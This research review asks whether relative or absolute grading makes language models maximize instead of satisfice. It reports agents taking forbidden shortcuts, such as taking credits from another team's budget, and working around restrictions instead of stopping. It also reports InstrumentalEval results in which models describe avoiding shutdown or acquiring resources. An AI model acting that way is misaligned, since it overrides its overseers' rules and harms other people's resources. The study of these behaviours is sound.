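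Both models largely succeeded with one quantity. With two, they often did well for a while and then let one rise far above its target. In one GPT-4o mini trial, the second quantity was already 287 units above its target at step 28. The model then added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and so on with few interruptions until it added 325 at step 99, when the quantity was almost 11,000 units too high. In another, the model kept both quantities near their targets until about step 42, then added 3 or 4 units to one of them at nearly every step and finished 227 units over.

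A different task offered two goods with diminishing returns, so a balanced mixture earned the most. In one trial Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a balanced mixture, but from step 11 it put its whole allowance of ten units into the first good. It ended with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. A hint that balance was needed improved results considerably, though some trials still failed.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behavior to that of a runaway optimizer and suggest that models may fall back on unbounded maximization when confused. But a model that maximized its reward would have kept each quantity at its target and divided its allowance between the two goods. These models were losing reward and were told so at every step. The steady sequence of 15, 20, 25 looks more like a model continuing the pattern of its earlier choices, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose call "self-imitation drift"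 and list as another possible explanation. Hiding those choices from the model would help distinguish the two explanations.

The paper prints selected examples of failure and gives no overall failure rates. A later account by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, makes the milder claim that the models only sometimes neglected the second quantity while the first ran away. Neither version varied how the models were trained, so the failures can't be traced to relative or absolute grades.

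### When agents stop working

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) come closer to directly testing when agents stop working. They asked coding agents to write programs that play games, including StarCraft II and an unpublished dungeon game. The agents had no budget or deadline, so each decided when its program was finished. Huang and Xiao counted a session as saturated once the agent had seen a result showing that the task was solved, such as a win rate of at least 95 per cent in its own test games of the dungeon game.

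Saturated sessions ended earlier than others, though the agents did some further polishing first. The pattern was clearest for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which never stopped after a failed check. All 14 of the sessions it ended itself were saturated. This behaviour fits satisficing, because success changed what the agents did, but it could also come from a maximizer with some regard for effort, since an agent that wins 95 per cent of its games has little left to gain. The agents also polished for longer in games that left more room for improvement. A target of 60 per cent would have been a better test, because agents that reached it would still have had much to gain.

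In the dungeon game, 91 per cent of sessions never became saturated. How much the model read and wrote before these sessions ended depended mainly on the model and hardly at all on the game, ranging from about 102,000 tokens of new input for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had neither reached the target nor kept trying to, which matches the agent in the first table that always puts in the same effort.

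Search agents show a similar gap between what they judge and what they do. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents correctly judged a failing source's results to be useless, but they rarely stopped searching and answered, even after five such judgments in a row. When the researchers stated a budget, most agents moved their stopping point to the deadline. An agent that uses whatever allowance it has isn't responding to whether more work is worthwhile. However, these agents hadn't found what they were looking for, so the result doesn't show whether they would have stopped once they had enough. Neither this study nor Huang and Xiao's compared models trained on different kinds of standard.

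### Reasoning past a correct answer

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, often keep reasoning after they have found the answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that in five such models, 41 to 52 per cent of reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its final answer. *DyCon* (2026) found that a correct answer typically appears in the first third to half of the reasoning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes resume thinking even when the user tells them to answer directly or supplies the correct answer.

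A model that keeps reasoning after reaching a correct answer doesn't know at the time that the answer is correct, so continuing may not be a failure to settle for enough. Researchers identify the first correct answer afterwards, by comparing each intermediate answer with the final answer or an answer key. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the first verified answer as a boundary without assuming that everything after it is redundant. Some of the later text is checking, and a satisficer has good reason to check whether it has met its target.

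*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates verbose overthinking, which wastes effort but leaves the answer correct, from harmful overthinking, in which the model abandons a correct answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured the harm at 379 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model held a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Continuing from those points lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with a few problems accounting for most of the loss. But across all unfinished reasoning chains, including those without a correct answer, six models kept or improved their answers by continuing. Continuing may therefore be the better choice for a model that can't tell whether its current answer is correct.

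A rising pass mark isn't needed to explain overthinking, because a pass-or-fail reward, which is an absolute standard, can also teach it. Suppose another thousand tokens of checking raise the chance of a correct answer from 90 to 95 per cent. If the reward doesn't penalise length, the average reward rises by 0.05, and training favours the extra checking. The measurements compare models and stopping points rather than relative and absolute rewards, so they don't show whether relative rewards make overthinking worse.

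### Instrumental goals and persistence

Some researchers test for maximizing indirectly, by looking for behavior that would help an agent pursue almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. InstrumentalEval is a set of 76 scenarios that invite a model to describe such behavior. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran it on 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. GPT-4o judged the answers.

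| Stage of training | Kind of grade | Answers showing instrumental behavior |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | None (imitation of examples) | 25.0% |
| After DPO | Preferences between pairs | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | Automatic checks | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | Automatic checks | 11.8% |

These results don't isolate the effect of the standard, because the stages also differ in their data, length and order. The rate rose after training on comparisons and eventually fell under automatic checks, but it was also at its highest during those checks. The rise after DPO may also be due to chance. Eighteen scenarios changed from no instrumental behavior to some, and eight changed the other way. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time. The fall between the first and last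 rows is better supported, since 13 scenarios improved and three got worse, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The rate also fell in a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

The scores depend heavily on the judge and the prompt. A second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the answers at step 200, but on 88 per cent at the end. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested the effect of adding a short passage to each scenario that either encouraged or forbade instrumental behavior. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to follow instructions, the rate of such behavior was 81.7 per cent with the encouraging passage and 2.8 per cent with the forbidding one. In the version trained for long reasoning, the rates were 73.2 and 4.2 per cent. The wording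 of the prompt made far more difference than the type of training, but Hoscilowicz didn't vary the type of standard.

A model that describes a plan to avoid shutdown may not carry it out. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on realistic office tasks on a computer. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget, that the rules usually forbade. The agents took the shortcut, or a similar one, in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, but telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

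A satisficer could easily produce this pattern. It doesn't need the shortcut when the official procedure can reach the target, and it looks for another way when the procedure fails. The tasks offered no reward for doing more than was required, so they can't show whether the same agents would have gone past the target. All ten models were already trained, and the study compared situations, not training standards.

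In 2026, AI companies reported incidents in which agents worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Such persistence is dangerous whatever its cause, but these incidents don't establish that a rising pass mark trains models to maximize. Most of the reported behavior looks like an agent breaking a rule to finish its task, rather than continuing after it was done. The reports also don't compare these agents with matched models trained on another kind of grade, so they can't isolate the effect of the grading.

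### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies trains two models that differ only in whether their grades are relative or absolute, and then tests whether each stops at a stated target. Two experiments from earlier sections come close. In Geng and colleagues' work on headings, the model trained on a fixed set of comparisons went far beyond its examples, while the model trained to imitate stayed much closer to them. But the two models differed in training method as well as in the standard, and nobody asked either of them for a particular number of headings. Yu's runs with and without division by the group's standard deviation isolate relative scaling much better, but Yu measured accuracy and answer length during training, not what the finished models do once they reach a target.

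A proper comparison would train two copies of one model on the same prompts, using a grader whose maximum score, if it has one, is out of reach. One copy would train on the best three of every ten answers it currently produces. The other would train on answers that pass a fixed mark, set so that both copies finished with similar scores and a similar KL divergence from the original model. Without that matching, stricter selection could explain any difference. Both copies would then face new tasks with stated targets, opportunities to exceed them that had a downside, and quantities to keep within a range. If the first copy overshot more often, the moving mark would be the likely cause. If they behaved alike, a developer worried about maximizers would do better to look at how strict the selection is and whether training ever rewards a model for stopping.
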